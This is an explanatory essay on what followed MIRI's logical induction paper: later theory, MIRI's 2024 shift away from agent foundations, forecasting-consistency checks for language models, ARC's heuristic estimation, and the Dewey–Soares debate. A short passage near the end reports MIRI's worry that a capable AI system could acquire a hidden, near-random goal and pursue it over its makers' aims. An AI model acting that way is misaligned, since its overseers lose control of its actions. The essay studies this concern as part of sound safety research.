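If one option always guarantees some reward that an efficient program can identify, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least that high. This protects the agent against schemes to take its money. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave a smaller, visible prize behind. The agent learns to leave the smaller prize because it gets more reward in the rounds when it does.

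Oesterheld and his co-authors use a similar case to explain why they do not judge agents by regret, the shortfall against the best alternative. Let p be the probability that the agent picks option A. Option A pays 0.25 + p/2, and option B pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always picks A gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because B would have paid 1. An agent that always picks B has no regret but gets only 0.25.

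Their most striking theorem shows that two of these agents playing a game can converge to any pattern of play, or one arbitrarily close to it, that gives each agent more than it could guarantee by sticking to a single move. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes cooperation. Calibrated players like those in the 2018 result would end up defecting, because defection is the best reply to every forecast.

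The proof is less encouraging than the theorem because it relies on unrepresentative tests of defection. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 0.7 each, mutual defection pays 0.3 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1. The agents in the proof cooperate in most rounds and estimate their payoff at, say, 0.4. They test the hypothesis "defect, and you will get 0.9" only in special rounds in which the opponent also defects. Each test therefore pays 0.3, and this poor record gives the agent a formally good reason to ignore the hypothesis. The second condition allows such tests. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is compatible with this kind of rationality, but other agents that meet the same conditions will mostly defect.

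The theory addresses some of the questions about decision rationality that Garrabrant and colleagues left open. It describes how an agent can learn to choose well, but not how long it should think. Oesterheld and his co-authors write that no theory could give the best way to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. Their agent also maximises only the current round's reward and behaves sensibly only in the limit.

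The new theory extends from belief to action but gives up most of the beliefs: a logical inductor prices every sentence, and its prices become coherent, while this agent makes only one estimate per round. The new paper leaves open whether stronger conditions would restore coherence. Garrabrant had noted in 2017 that simply maximising expected reward with a logical inductor's probabilities fails because of the problem of actions the agent does not take. The new theory therefore keeps the 2016 paper's method, in which all efficient rivals compete and money records their success, but uses none of its theorems. The new paper describes the theory as "in part inspired" by logical induction.

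### Work in 2025 and 2026

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) listed two gaps in the theory of logical inductors. The theory set no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do, and it gave no usable estimate of how much computation a task needs. The auction makes some progress on the agent's own computational requirements, but it closes neither gap.

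Mathematicians can still find the original theory in current surveys. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses programs that cooperate only if they can prove something about each other. It offers logical induction as one answer to the question of what such a program should believe when it runs out of time to find proofs.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), on the limits of computable inductive logic, gives a coherent assignment of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic. A program can approach these probabilities through successive guesses but never finish computing them. The same is true of the limiting prices P∞, which are also coherent. But the 2026 example gives every sentence a probability of 0 or 1, including those the axioms leave undecided, so it shows that coherence alone is a weak requirement.

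Other recent work on agents that reason about each other uses reflective oracles, an idea older than logical induction. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, and it answers at random where a definite reply would lead to contradiction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) builds such an oracle from finer and finer approximations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a fixed point to find an oracle whose answers match what a predictor using that oracle would compute. As Demski and Garrabrant had already noted, the main drawback of models based on reflective oracles is that their agents have unlimited processing power and are logically omniscient. This line of work therefore does not address the problem that logical induction was meant to solve.

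### The 2020 benchmark

Soares told donors in 2016 that he hoped for a fully naturalized AIXI by 2020. There is no sign that MIRI ever claimed to have one, and its review of 2020, published that December, does not mention AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as their example of an agent they feel they understand, and write that they want to understand agents inside their environment equally well. They write of optimisation by such agents that "we can't currently say what it is even in theory".

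MIRI therefore missed the benchmark by a wide margin. Soares's more modest hope was for concrete progress on one topic, and logical induction had already achieved that in 2016. In the following years, researchers added some useful results to the theory of embedded agents, but nobody combined them into a single theory.

### MIRI turns to other work

One reason is that MIRI stopped giving these problems most of its attention soon after the paper came out. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, agent foundations was a main focus from 2013, but from 2017 to 2020 the institute focused primarily on new, more engineering-heavy projects. Open Philanthropy made its $3.75 million grant in 2017. The grant was general support, so MIRI was free to spend it on these projects, and it did not pay mainly for more results like logical induction.

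In December 2020 Soares wrote, in a review MIRI published, that the new research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". It had aimed to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, but part of the reason for losing hope was a sense of "moving too slowly". His assessment did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale. That year Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a new framework for dividing a situation into an agent and its environment.

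The worry about time later affected agent foundations as well. MIRI (2024) wrote that it began cutting its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development, so its top priority was now communication and policy.

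In June, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. It praised the team's "stellar work", but Yudkowsky and Soares, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, had sponsored the team and no longer expected such research to produce significant results in the time available. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both.

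A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) found the decision odd, because if MIRI wanted a pause in AI development, it presumably wanted someone to use the extra time for research of this kind. Someone replied from MIRI's side that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it. They added that it was good on balance that such work existed. This was a judgement about speed and priorities, and it leaves open whether the research would succeed with more time.

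### Who continues the work

Demski lost his job in the same change. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he wrote that he would mostly carry on as before and asked readers for monthly donations. His main subject is "tiling", the question of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its safety-relevant properties. He considers this largely a question of when one intelligence can trust another, so it follows on from the self-trust theorem.

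He also criticised MIRI's secrecy. He thought private research lacked the feedback that public research gets, and that this slowed it down significantly, though some at MIRI disagreed. He wrote that there had always been an idea that something would happen if the researchers found a good enough result, but it was never clear to him what. The criticism is serious because he worked inside the programme and still believes in its subject.

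AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, tried to provide a new home for several of the former MIRI researchers. According to one comment on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, it raised relatively little money, and the researchers mostly had to apply for funding individually. In spring 2026 it held a month-long seminar near Prague for thirty participants, with Demski and Kosoy among the mentors.

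*AFFINE a retrospective* describes a field that still lacks a satisfactory statement of its central problems. The seminar's organisers told participants not to attempt anything on which they could make significant progress in a month. Participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10, but a funder can learn little from that rating.

The organisers also think AI has changed which skills are scarce. Current models are very good at well-specified technical mathematics, and Demski told them that Claude 4.8 had passed a tipping point for him, letting him keep making progress. They expect finding the right questions to remain the bottleneck. If they are right, the proofs in a paper like "Logical Induction" are now the easy part, but people are still needed to come up with its definition of exploitation. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January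 and hopes to add a longer fellowship.

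## Has it informed any practical AI system?

No AI system in practical use is known to contain a logical inductor or a method derived from one. One small program runs the algorithm for teaching, and a few researchers have built further theory on the paper. The applied work most similar to logical induction scores language models' forecasts or estimates what neural networks will do. That work either credits older ideas or attempts something that logical induction does not do.

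Six searches of arXiv papers and one web search for code turned up no practical AI system informed by logical induction. One may still exist, because the searches did not cover every paper that cites logical induction, and companies do not publish everything they build.

Garrabrant and colleagues thought logical inductors were ready for a theoretical use, as a "drop-in replacement" for the logically omniscient reasoners in models of game theory, economics and AI. They did not promise a practical system.

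### The algorithm in Python

Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is a software package that follows the published algorithm step by step. It accompanies a guide for software engineers, and its programmer put simplicity ahead of speed. At each update, the user supplies one observation and one trader. The full algorithm lists every possible trader, which would make testing hopeless, so the user picks interesting ones by hand.

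The package includes an example with two updates. After the first, the program gives "the sky is blue" a probability of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" a probability of 0, although the first sentence implies the second. After the second update, the probabilities are reversed. The algorithm allows this because it only has to set prices that the traders who have joined so far cannot exploit, and the one trader in the market at the first update evidently did not bet on the connection between the sentences.

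The code handles toy problems like this one but would not handle much larger ones. To cap a trader's losses, it copies the trader's formula for placing orders into a larger formula, and the number of copies grows exponentially with the number of sentences. A short list of hand-picked traders also provides none of the paper's guarantees, which require every efficient trader to join eventually.

### Betting on claims that nobody can settle

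The clearest case of research that builds on the paper is also theoretical. A prediction market, in which people bet on whether claims are true, can pay out only once someone announces the answer. This is a problem for claims such as the twin prime conjecture, which states that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, like 11 and 13. Checking individual numbers cannot prove or refute it. A market that paid out when someone found a proof would estimate the chance of a proof, not the chance that the conjecture is true.

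Checking a claim on the numbers up to higher and higher limits doesn't show that it holds for the numbers as a whole. For example, "some number is at least as large as every number" is true of the numbers up to any limit but false of the numbers as a whole.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, propose that traders buy the right to play a game. For a share in the twin prime conjecture, the opponent names a number, such as a million, and the holder must name a pair of twin primes above it. Anyone can check the answer, and the winner gets $1. The price of the share is what traders will pay to play. A trader who is certain the conjecture is true but cannot find large twin primes should therefore pay less than $1.

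They explicitly draw on logical induction, which they call the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty, and they also use a market whose traders are polynomial-time programs. But they present their framework as an "alternative", partly because a logical inductor depends on a particular set of axioms and cannot provide a reason to trust them.

In the limit, a logical inductor gives a claim such as "some number has property P" at least as high a probability as the claim that any particular number has P. Their further objection, that logical induction does not address how these claims relate, is therefore overstated. A logical inductor does not meet Gaifman's stronger condition, but no method of this kind can.

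Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call their construction "a very theoretical framework" but add that an ordinary exchange could run a simple version of it.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's later paper, *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025), is closer to AI engineering. It proposes agents that make decisions through an internal market, in which small programs bid for the right to act. Suppose one program buys this right for 40 cents, takes an action that earns a reward of 10 cents, and sells the right to the next program for 50 cents. It makes 20 cents and can afford higher bids in future, so programs that improve the situation gain influence.

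The proposal cites logical induction, along with Oesterheld's theory, to support the idea that markets can model reasoners with limited computing power. But its mechanism comes from older work, particularly John Holland's "bucket brigade" and Eric Baum's "Hayek machine", in which programs also paid each other for the chance to act. The proposal appeared in a conference track for "blue sky" ideas. Logical induction helped motivate the design, which would still make sense without it.

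*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) is the most promising candidate for a practical method that really draws on the logical induction paper. It proposes "bounded Dutch books" as a training objective for language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Garrabrant and colleagues adapted the old Dutch book argument to mathematics by limiting the bookmaker, and the 2026 paper cites their work. But it also cites Boaz Barak and David Steurer, who worked on pseudo-distributions, which Terence Tao had mentioned in 2016 as another way to model limited observers. The citation of logical induction alone does not show where the idea came from.

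In *Math for AI safety*, Lionel Levine proposes that programs could use logical induction to predict each other before they find proofs, but this is still only a suggestion. The proof-based approach to cooperation that it would supplement is further along. Levine reports that researchers have formalised that approach in the proof-checking language Lean and automated how cooperation proofs are written for pairs of programs.

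### Scoring forecasts by an arbitrageur's profit

Betting against a reasoner's probabilities has become a practical test for language models, though the test's inventors do not credit logical induction. People can check immediately whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other, even if the outcomes won't be known until 2028. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

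Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. If the prices never moved, an arbitrageur could make unlimited profit from any inconsistency like this by trading more shares. Paleka and colleagues therefore use a market maker that changes its prices as people trade. A trader who moves a price from p to q earns ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it does not.

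The arbitrageur moves both prices from 60% to 50%. It loses about 18 cents on the party that wins, since ln(0.5/0.6) ≈ −0.18, and gains about 22 cents on the party that loses, since ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.22. It therefore makes about 4 cents whoever wins, and this profit is the model's inconsistency score.

The score depends on how extreme the forecasts are. Probabilities of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite miss adding up to 100% by ten points, as do 89% and 1%, but the first pair costs the model about 1 cent and the second almost 6 cents. This seems right, because 89% for the event implies 11% for its opposite, which is very different from 1%, while 50% and 60% are fairly similar.

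One of the ten checks is that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, should equal the chance of both. For example, if the model gives A a 50% chance, and B a 40% chance if A happens, it should give a 20% chance that both happen.

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 they generated from news articles. They correlated the forecasters' inconsistency with their Brier scores, the average squared error of the forecasts once the answers are known. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency predicted the errors perfectly.

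| Measure compared with forecasting error | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check (A, B if A, both) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check (an event and its opposite) | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "Or" check | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Mistakes on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check did well on both sets of questions, so its result is probably not just luck. The overall score, however, predicted forecasting errors only slightly better than a general knowledge exam did, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

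They also tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and replaced its answers with the prices an arbitrageur would move them to. This made the answers more consistent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably improve consistency on other checks or the accuracy of the forecasts.

A difference from logical induction helps explain this disappointing result. The arbitrageur makes money only when a model's answers are inconsistent, so a model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check perfectly. The arbitrage score measures coherence but lacks the pressure to learn from results, which logical induction provides by letting traders profit from a poor forecasting record.

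Paleka and colleagues write that their score may be seen as "motivated by Dutch Book Arguments". They take the market maker from the economist Robin Hanson and do not cite logical induction. However, Pallavi Sudhir, who helped develop the score and devised the program for improving forecasts, had written at length about logical induction earlier that year. Logical induction may well have influenced the work, but the same method follows easily from Hanson's market maker and the traditional Dutch book.

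Other market methods for language models have even less in common with logical induction. In *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025), one copy of a model gave a probability for a claim and another copy argued for changing it. This was repeated until the last three probabilities were within 20 points of each other, up to a maximum of ten times. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, accuracy rose by an average of 2.7 points for GPT models, 6.1 for Qwen and 5.0 for Llama. On a test of judgements about justice, Qwen models gained 10 points, but the other two families lost about one.

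Gho and colleagues call the second copy a trader, but they instruct it to move the probability as far as it can, whereas a trader in logical induction makes money only if the price was wrong. They do not cite logical induction, and they trace their method to a 2020 proposal for AI safety through market making.

### The Alignment Research Center's heuristic arguments

Research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, comes closest to applying a theory of logical uncertainty to neural networks. Christiano had reviewed logical induction for Open Philanthropy, and Mark Xu, who also worked on ARC's approach, wrote a guide to logical induction. Both knew the theory well but decided they needed something different.

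*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) begins with the informal arguments that mathematicians use to guess whether a conjecture is true. For example, a number near 10,000 has about a 1 in 9 chance of being prime. Someone who knows nothing about how "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are related can treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities. The hundred numbers after 10,000 should then contain about one pair of twin primes. The same reasoning suggests that there are infinitely many pairs.

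Such an estimate can change when someone notices a connection. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. This and the other known corrections raise the expected number of twin primes by about 30%. Sometimes a correction invalidates the argument. Multiplying probabilities would also suggest that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one number in each such pair must be even.

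Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that takes a claim and a set of such arguments and returns a sensible estimate. Judging from a random sample, they thought such arguments could support more than three quarters of the unsolved problems in number theory listed on Wikipedia. They gave six conditions for a good estimator, including that irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate and that the estimate for a sum should be the sum of the estimates. They knew of no program that met all six.

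When he wrote about Fermat primes, Yuan had hoped logical induction would help with this problem. Christiano and colleagues explain why it does not. A logical inductor shown the argument above would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture, although it would eventually learn to trust such arguments if they kept leading to good predictions. Christiano and colleagues allow that theories of this kind "may help clarify the standards" for a heuristic estimator, but conclude that the theories "do not constitute a good heuristic estimator themselves".

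Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), names a 2012 blog post by Terence Tao as perhaps the closest earlier work outside ARC. Tao used the presumption of independence to argue that the abc conjecture is probably true. Soares had mentioned the conjecture when he announced logical induction, but the reason to believe it came from Tao's method.

### From prime numbers to neural networks

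The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in these arguments because testing can miss rare failures. If an AI system behaves catastrophically on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an argument based on the system's structure might catch it. ARC plans to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is acceptably small, according to its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.

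Christiano and colleagues started by trying to estimate how often a circuit, which is a fixed network of operations such as AND and OR, outputs 1 on random inputs. The simplest method treats every operation as independent of the others. In one small example, two parts of the circuit share an input, so this method gives 30/64, or about 47%, when the true answer is 25%. A better method keeps track of such correlations, but the one they tried in 2022, cumulant propagation, often produced probabilities below 0 or above 1.

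ARC's researchers later tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from real networks. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton reported that methods that analyzed the network's internals did better than simple random sampling. But sampling that focused on the inputs most likely to produce the rare output did best.

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose a more specific goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding neural network outputs. ARC conjectures that whatever one can estimate by sampling, one can estimate at least as well from the network's structure.

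For example, suppose an artificial neuron's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron outputs the input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Calculus gives the exact average output, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random trials instead would typically give an error of about 0.006, and cutting that error to a tenth would take a hundred times as many trials. In a wide layer with random weights, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its input is close to normal. A program can therefore pass a description of the distribution from layer to layer without running the network on any input.

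*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports success with this approach on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest kinds of neural network. For wide MLPs with random weights, the method from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is substantially more efficient than sampling, both in theory and in experiments. The UK AI Security Institute helped fund the work. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the algorithm as a form of the 2022 cumulant propagation method. It adds that the algorithm's accuracy depended on new details, which ARC found only because it had set out to beat sampling.

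In about four years, this work progressed from an abstract question about mathematical guesswork to a method that works on neural networks. It has not yet reached practical systems, because the method works on networks with random weights, as they are before training, and a trained network is useful or dangerous because of the structure it has learned.

Logical induction appears to have contributed little to this progress. It learns from how similar claims turned out, as sampling does, whereas ARC wants estimates that come from reasons. ARC has also looked for a precise way to state that a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable, and logical inductors have a similar property, since no efficient rule can find a lasting bias in their prices. But ARC rejected one formal version of this idea after running into difficulties even with small, simple sets of arguments, and its 2026 algorithm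 does not require a market or traders.

### The two uses that MIRI suggested

In its 2016 announcement, MIRI suggested that logical induction might lead to new ensemble methods and might help AI systems infer people's preferences from behaviour that includes mistakes.

Soares had in mind an ensemble for managing logical uncertainty, and none of the methods described above is of that kind. The market-based agents of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh combine many programs, but they do so to choose actions. Engineers do have a simple ensemble method for mathematical questions, which is to ask a language model the same question many times and take the most common answer. This often improves accuracy, but majority voting is much older than logical induction.

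Researchers already had a simple way to allow for human mistakes. They assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one at random, and make worse choices less often. In one common version, people choose an option that is worse by 3 units of value about 5% of the time. A losing chess move of that size is then about 20 times as likely from a player who wants to lose as from one who wants to win. But if only one player in a thousand wants to lose, the odds are still about 50 to 1 that the move was a mistake. Companies that train language models on people's ratings commonly use a similar assumption.

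This model treats all losing moves alike if they are equally damaging, even though overlooking a trap five moves deep is more forgivable than leaving the queen where the opponent can take it. MIRI had therefore identified a real weakness. But logical induction does not predict which mistakes a player will make, so a program that looks only two moves ahead would be a better model of the player and much easier to run.

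### AI mathematics in 2026

Mathematics would be an obvious place for logical induction to help, if it helps anywhere. AI systems now solve major open problems, and as Levine notes in *Math for AI safety*, their output often includes a proof that a computer can check. Once a proof passes that check, nobody needs a probability that the theorem is true. Probabilities would be useful earlier, when a system is deciding whether to prove a conjecture or look for a counterexample, and how long to keep trying.

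It is unclear how the most successful systems make these decisions, or how well calibrated their judgements of truth are. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tests a related ability on 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved spaces. It compares ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's confidence that it could resolve them with its actual results. The model substantially overestimated its ability, but its confidence was still useful for ranking the conjectures.

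A forecaster can rank problems well but give inaccurate probabilities. Suppose a model gives the problems in three groups a 90%, 80% and 70% chance of being solved, then solves only 30%, 20% and 10% of them. It ranks the groups correctly, so a mathematician could use it to choose where to start, but each probability is 60 percentage points too high. A trader who sold shares at the model's prices would make an average of 60 cents on each. If the trader could keep doing this forever with limited risk, the model would fail the logical induction criterion.

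The study is about whether the model can solve a problem, not whether a conjecture is true. Most mathematicians are confident that there are infinitely many twin primes, but they would be much less confident that they could prove it in an afternoon. Logical induction could in principle cover both questions, because whether a given program will find a proof within an hour is also a fact about a computation. But a much simpler way to get better figures by next month is to record how often the model succeeds when its estimate is 80%, and adjust the estimates to match.

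Logical induction is unlikely to have played a direct part in these systems. A language model learns which statements are plausible by training on huge amounts of text and on problems with known answers. It does not search for prices that a list of traders cannot exploit, and few researchers who worked on logical induction expected a practical system to do so.

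## Does a good theorem show that the research will help align AI?

Critch presented logical induction to effective altruists in 2016, in a talk whose title described it as "progress in AI alignment". That description follows from the theorem only if one accepts several further claims, and the paper supports the earlier ones much better than the last.

### From the theorem to safer AI

The argument has four premises:

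1. The theorem is true, and it was hard to get.
2. It answers a question that MIRI's agenda posed.
3. The agenda will produce more answers like it.
4. Those answers will help people build safe AI systems.

Soares and Fallenstein stated much of this in their 2014 *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*. They argued that researchers could make progress on foundational problems now, and that this progress would make aligned systems easier to develop later.

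The theorem is almost certainly true. It is less clear how hard it was to prove, since the betting method had precedents. Difficulty matters here only as a sign of the researchers' ability, because a theorem that made AI safe would be worth far more than one that didn't, even if it was easier to prove.

The second premise is also well supported, since logical induction has most of the features people wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. The third premise has some support, because a team that has solved one problem of this kind is more likely to solve another. The fourth is about future AI systems and the people who will build them, which the paper's theorems don't cover.

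To use invented numbers, suppose a donor thinks the agenda has a 30% chance of yielding good mathematics, and that such mathematics would have a 10% chance of helping to make AI safe. The chance of both is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. The donor then reads the paper and raises the 30% to 80%, but learns nothing about whether the mathematics would help. The chance of both rises only to 8%, and even certainty about the mathematics would bring it only to 10%. If the donor had instead learned something that raised the 10% to 40%, the chance of both would have risen to 12% with the first figure still at 30%.

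Still, 8% is more than two and a half times 3%. If the donor's other options are about as good as a 5% chance here, the paper should change where the money goes. A theorem can therefore be a sound reason to fund a programme that will probably never make AI safer. Open Philanthropy gave a similar explanation for its 2017 grant.

### Dewey's estimate

Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy wrote a 2017 essay mostly about the fourth premise. He posted it as a snapshot of his views and thought parts of it would very likely turn out to be wrong.

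Dewey talked with MIRI many times but had trouble getting a crisp argument for HRAD, so he wrote down the version he found most compelling. In this version, advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide, its designers will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic. The designers therefore need to understand deeply what they are doing. This is an argument for basic science, and Dewey granted that basic science has an outstanding record, citing Faraday and Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing.

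He agreed with much of it. He thought existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying, for most or all of the reasons MIRI gave, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI system if they had no description of how it worked that made them confident in it. But he doubted that HRAD would provide such a description.

Dewey gave HRAD about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI if the work reached a high level of maturity and little other alignment research took place. He expected plenty of other research, so he lowered this to about 10%, the figure he considered relevant to decisions. Both estimates are conditional on HRAD succeeding on its own terms, so a theorem showing that the work was going well could not directly raise either.

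Dewey's main reason was a lack of precedents. HRAD aims at what he called a complete axiomatic description, a set of axioms that fully describes some aspect of reasoning. He had found no case in which anyone used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were the closest existing work, and neither seemed applicable. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He thought work on logical uncertainty might inspire people in the same way, but this was a much weaker case than the one he thought MIRI was making.

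He also worried that when engineers approximate an ideal theory, the approximation may lose the properties that made the theory attractive. Even if someone could describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, the description might not help anyone see how the network works or how it might fail.

HRAD also had fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than Dewey would have expected of very promising work. Researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI promoted, such as how to specify human values and how to build systems that accept correction, so MIRI's position outside academia may not explain this. The best counterexample he knew was MIRI's decision theory, which had won few advocates among philosophers even though he was pretty sure it was a significant step forward for philosophy. He was relying on a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated it and thought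 so, and he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers for HRAD. Logical induction did help with this objection, because the machine learning researcher whose review Open Philanthropy cited that October was at least one such advocate.

Finally, Dewey preferred training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach he based largely on Paul Christiano's writing. Such a system would not need a perfect model of human judgement. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they do not want the system to kill them, and a system that is roughly right will ask when it is unsure. Dewey thought this approach would leave HRAD little to add, though he allowed that it might need a theory of logical uncertainty to work reliably. Companies now train language models on human writing and human feedback, which is much closer to Dewey's preferred approach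 than to MIRI's formalisms. That supports his guess about what kind of AI would come, but it doesn't settle whether such training will keep very powerful systems safe.

The theorem could matter indirectly even to someone with Dewey's views. He thought the chance that MIRI was closer to the truth than he was should be put above 1%, because its staff were thoughtful and had a good record of thinking about AI risk. If logical induction shows that MIRI has good judgement, it is a reason to trust MIRI more about the fourth premise too. I think this is a weak reason. The result shows that MIRI could pick a mathematical problem that its methods could solve, and a person can be very good at that without knowing what engineers will need.

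Dewey still wanted funders to support enough HRAD research to find out whether it was important, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size for that. Few others would pay for HRAD, so a grant would make a real difference if the work proved important.

### Soares's reply

Soares replied in the comments that the basic case was a decent summary, but he changed the step about minor mistakes. He meant early design choices that look small but later make a system extremely hard to align. His example was the C programming language, whose designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, that decision was still a major source of security flaws.

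He also thought a serious flaw would usually not cause a catastrophe. A careful team would be more likely to find that its system didn't work, or that the system was plainly misaligned and the team couldn't fix it in a reasonable time. On this view, the theory is useful because it gets such a team to a safe design sooner.

Soares thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. His better precedent was Bayesian probability. He wrote that Bayesian justifications are useful in machine learning, and that a good formal model of reasoning under logical uncertainty would probably be useful in similar ways.

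He gave no worked example, but there is a standard one. Suppose a program fits a line y = wx to some data. Engineers often have it minimise the total squared error plus a penalty, λw², which discourages large values of w. This looks like a rule of thumb. But suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with variance σ², and that before seeing the data one's uncertainty about w was normal around zero with variance τ². Then Bayes's rule shows that the most probable w is exactly the one that minimises this sum, with

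λ = σ²/τ².

If σ² is 4 and τ² is 1, the penalty should be 4w². The theory explains why the penalty works and how strong to make it, even though the program never does a full Bayesian calculation.

This partially answers Dewey, since probability theory is an axiomatic account of reasoning and engineers do use it. But anyone can apply Bayes's rule exactly to a small problem, and the formula for λ comes from such a calculation. Nobody is known to have derived a comparable formula from logical induction for a system in practical use. Soares, who also cited Shannon, Turing and Judea Pearl, chose his examples from theories that had already proved useful, as Dewey did with Faraday and Einstein. To estimate how likely a new theory is to prove useful, one would also have to count the elegant theories that nobody ever used.

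Dewey had written that successful attempts to apply such theories to real systems would be most likely to change his mind. *Agent foundations*, an essay on whether the field is mathematics or science, contrasts scientific theories, which are tested by predicting new observations, with theorems, which need not reflect anything real. A possible case of successful application has since come up in an online argument about the field. A critic complained that the field had never produced testable predictions about current systems. Someone replied that Peter Bloem had apparently improved a model's text prediction by first training it on a task resembling Solomonoff induction, but admitted to not having looked into the work. If the report is right, it weakens Dewey's claim about precedents. But the work concerns Solomonoff's theory rather than logical induction, and it made a model more capable,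 not safer.

### How the theory was supposed to help

MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to a post in which Jessica Taylor set out the main motivations for HRAD. Taylor distinguished reasoning that a system's designers understand from reasoning that arises inside the system without their understanding it. The designers of the Go program AlphaGo, for example, understood its search through possible moves and its training by self-play, but not what its neural network was doing when it suggested a move.

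As Taylor described it, MIRI worried that the first AI systems able to change the course of the world would be good at working out the consequences of actions, and that by default this ability would arise in parts of the system that nobody understood. It would probably come with a more or less random goal, which the system would pursue instead of its makers' aims. MIRI hoped to find a simple core of good reasoning through theory, so that designers could build the ability in where they could see it. The designers would still have to direct it at the right objective.

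Taylor acknowledged that nobody had clearly argued that problems like decision theory were the right way to find this core, and that the choice rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to defend explicitly. Taylor also acknowledged that the kind of search AlphaGo used already handled part of the problem of logical uncertainty without a full theory, and that this had not caused trouble so far. One commenter expected the reasoning inside advanced systems to be "a pile of hacks" with no simple description.

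In reply to Taylor, Soares wrote that he did not think designers needed to understand good reasoning to build a highly capable AI, and that he would have been less worried if he had thought so. This adds a condition to the fourth premise. If people can build powerful AI without the theory, the theory will help only if it is ready in time and developers choose to use it.

None of this requires anyone to install logical induction in a machine. In *My take on agent foundations*, Alex Zhu described the idea of doing so as a common misconception. Zhu thought the algorithm mattered mainly because its existence proves that the logical induction criterion can be met. Zhu expected a future aligned AI to meet the criterion while looking very little like the algorithm, and hoped people could use the criterion to verify that a system would never get permanently stuck in a mistaken pattern of belief.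 Zhu had not discussed the post with MIRI, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) listed Zhu as unaffiliated when they awarded Zhu a prize for posts on AI alignment.

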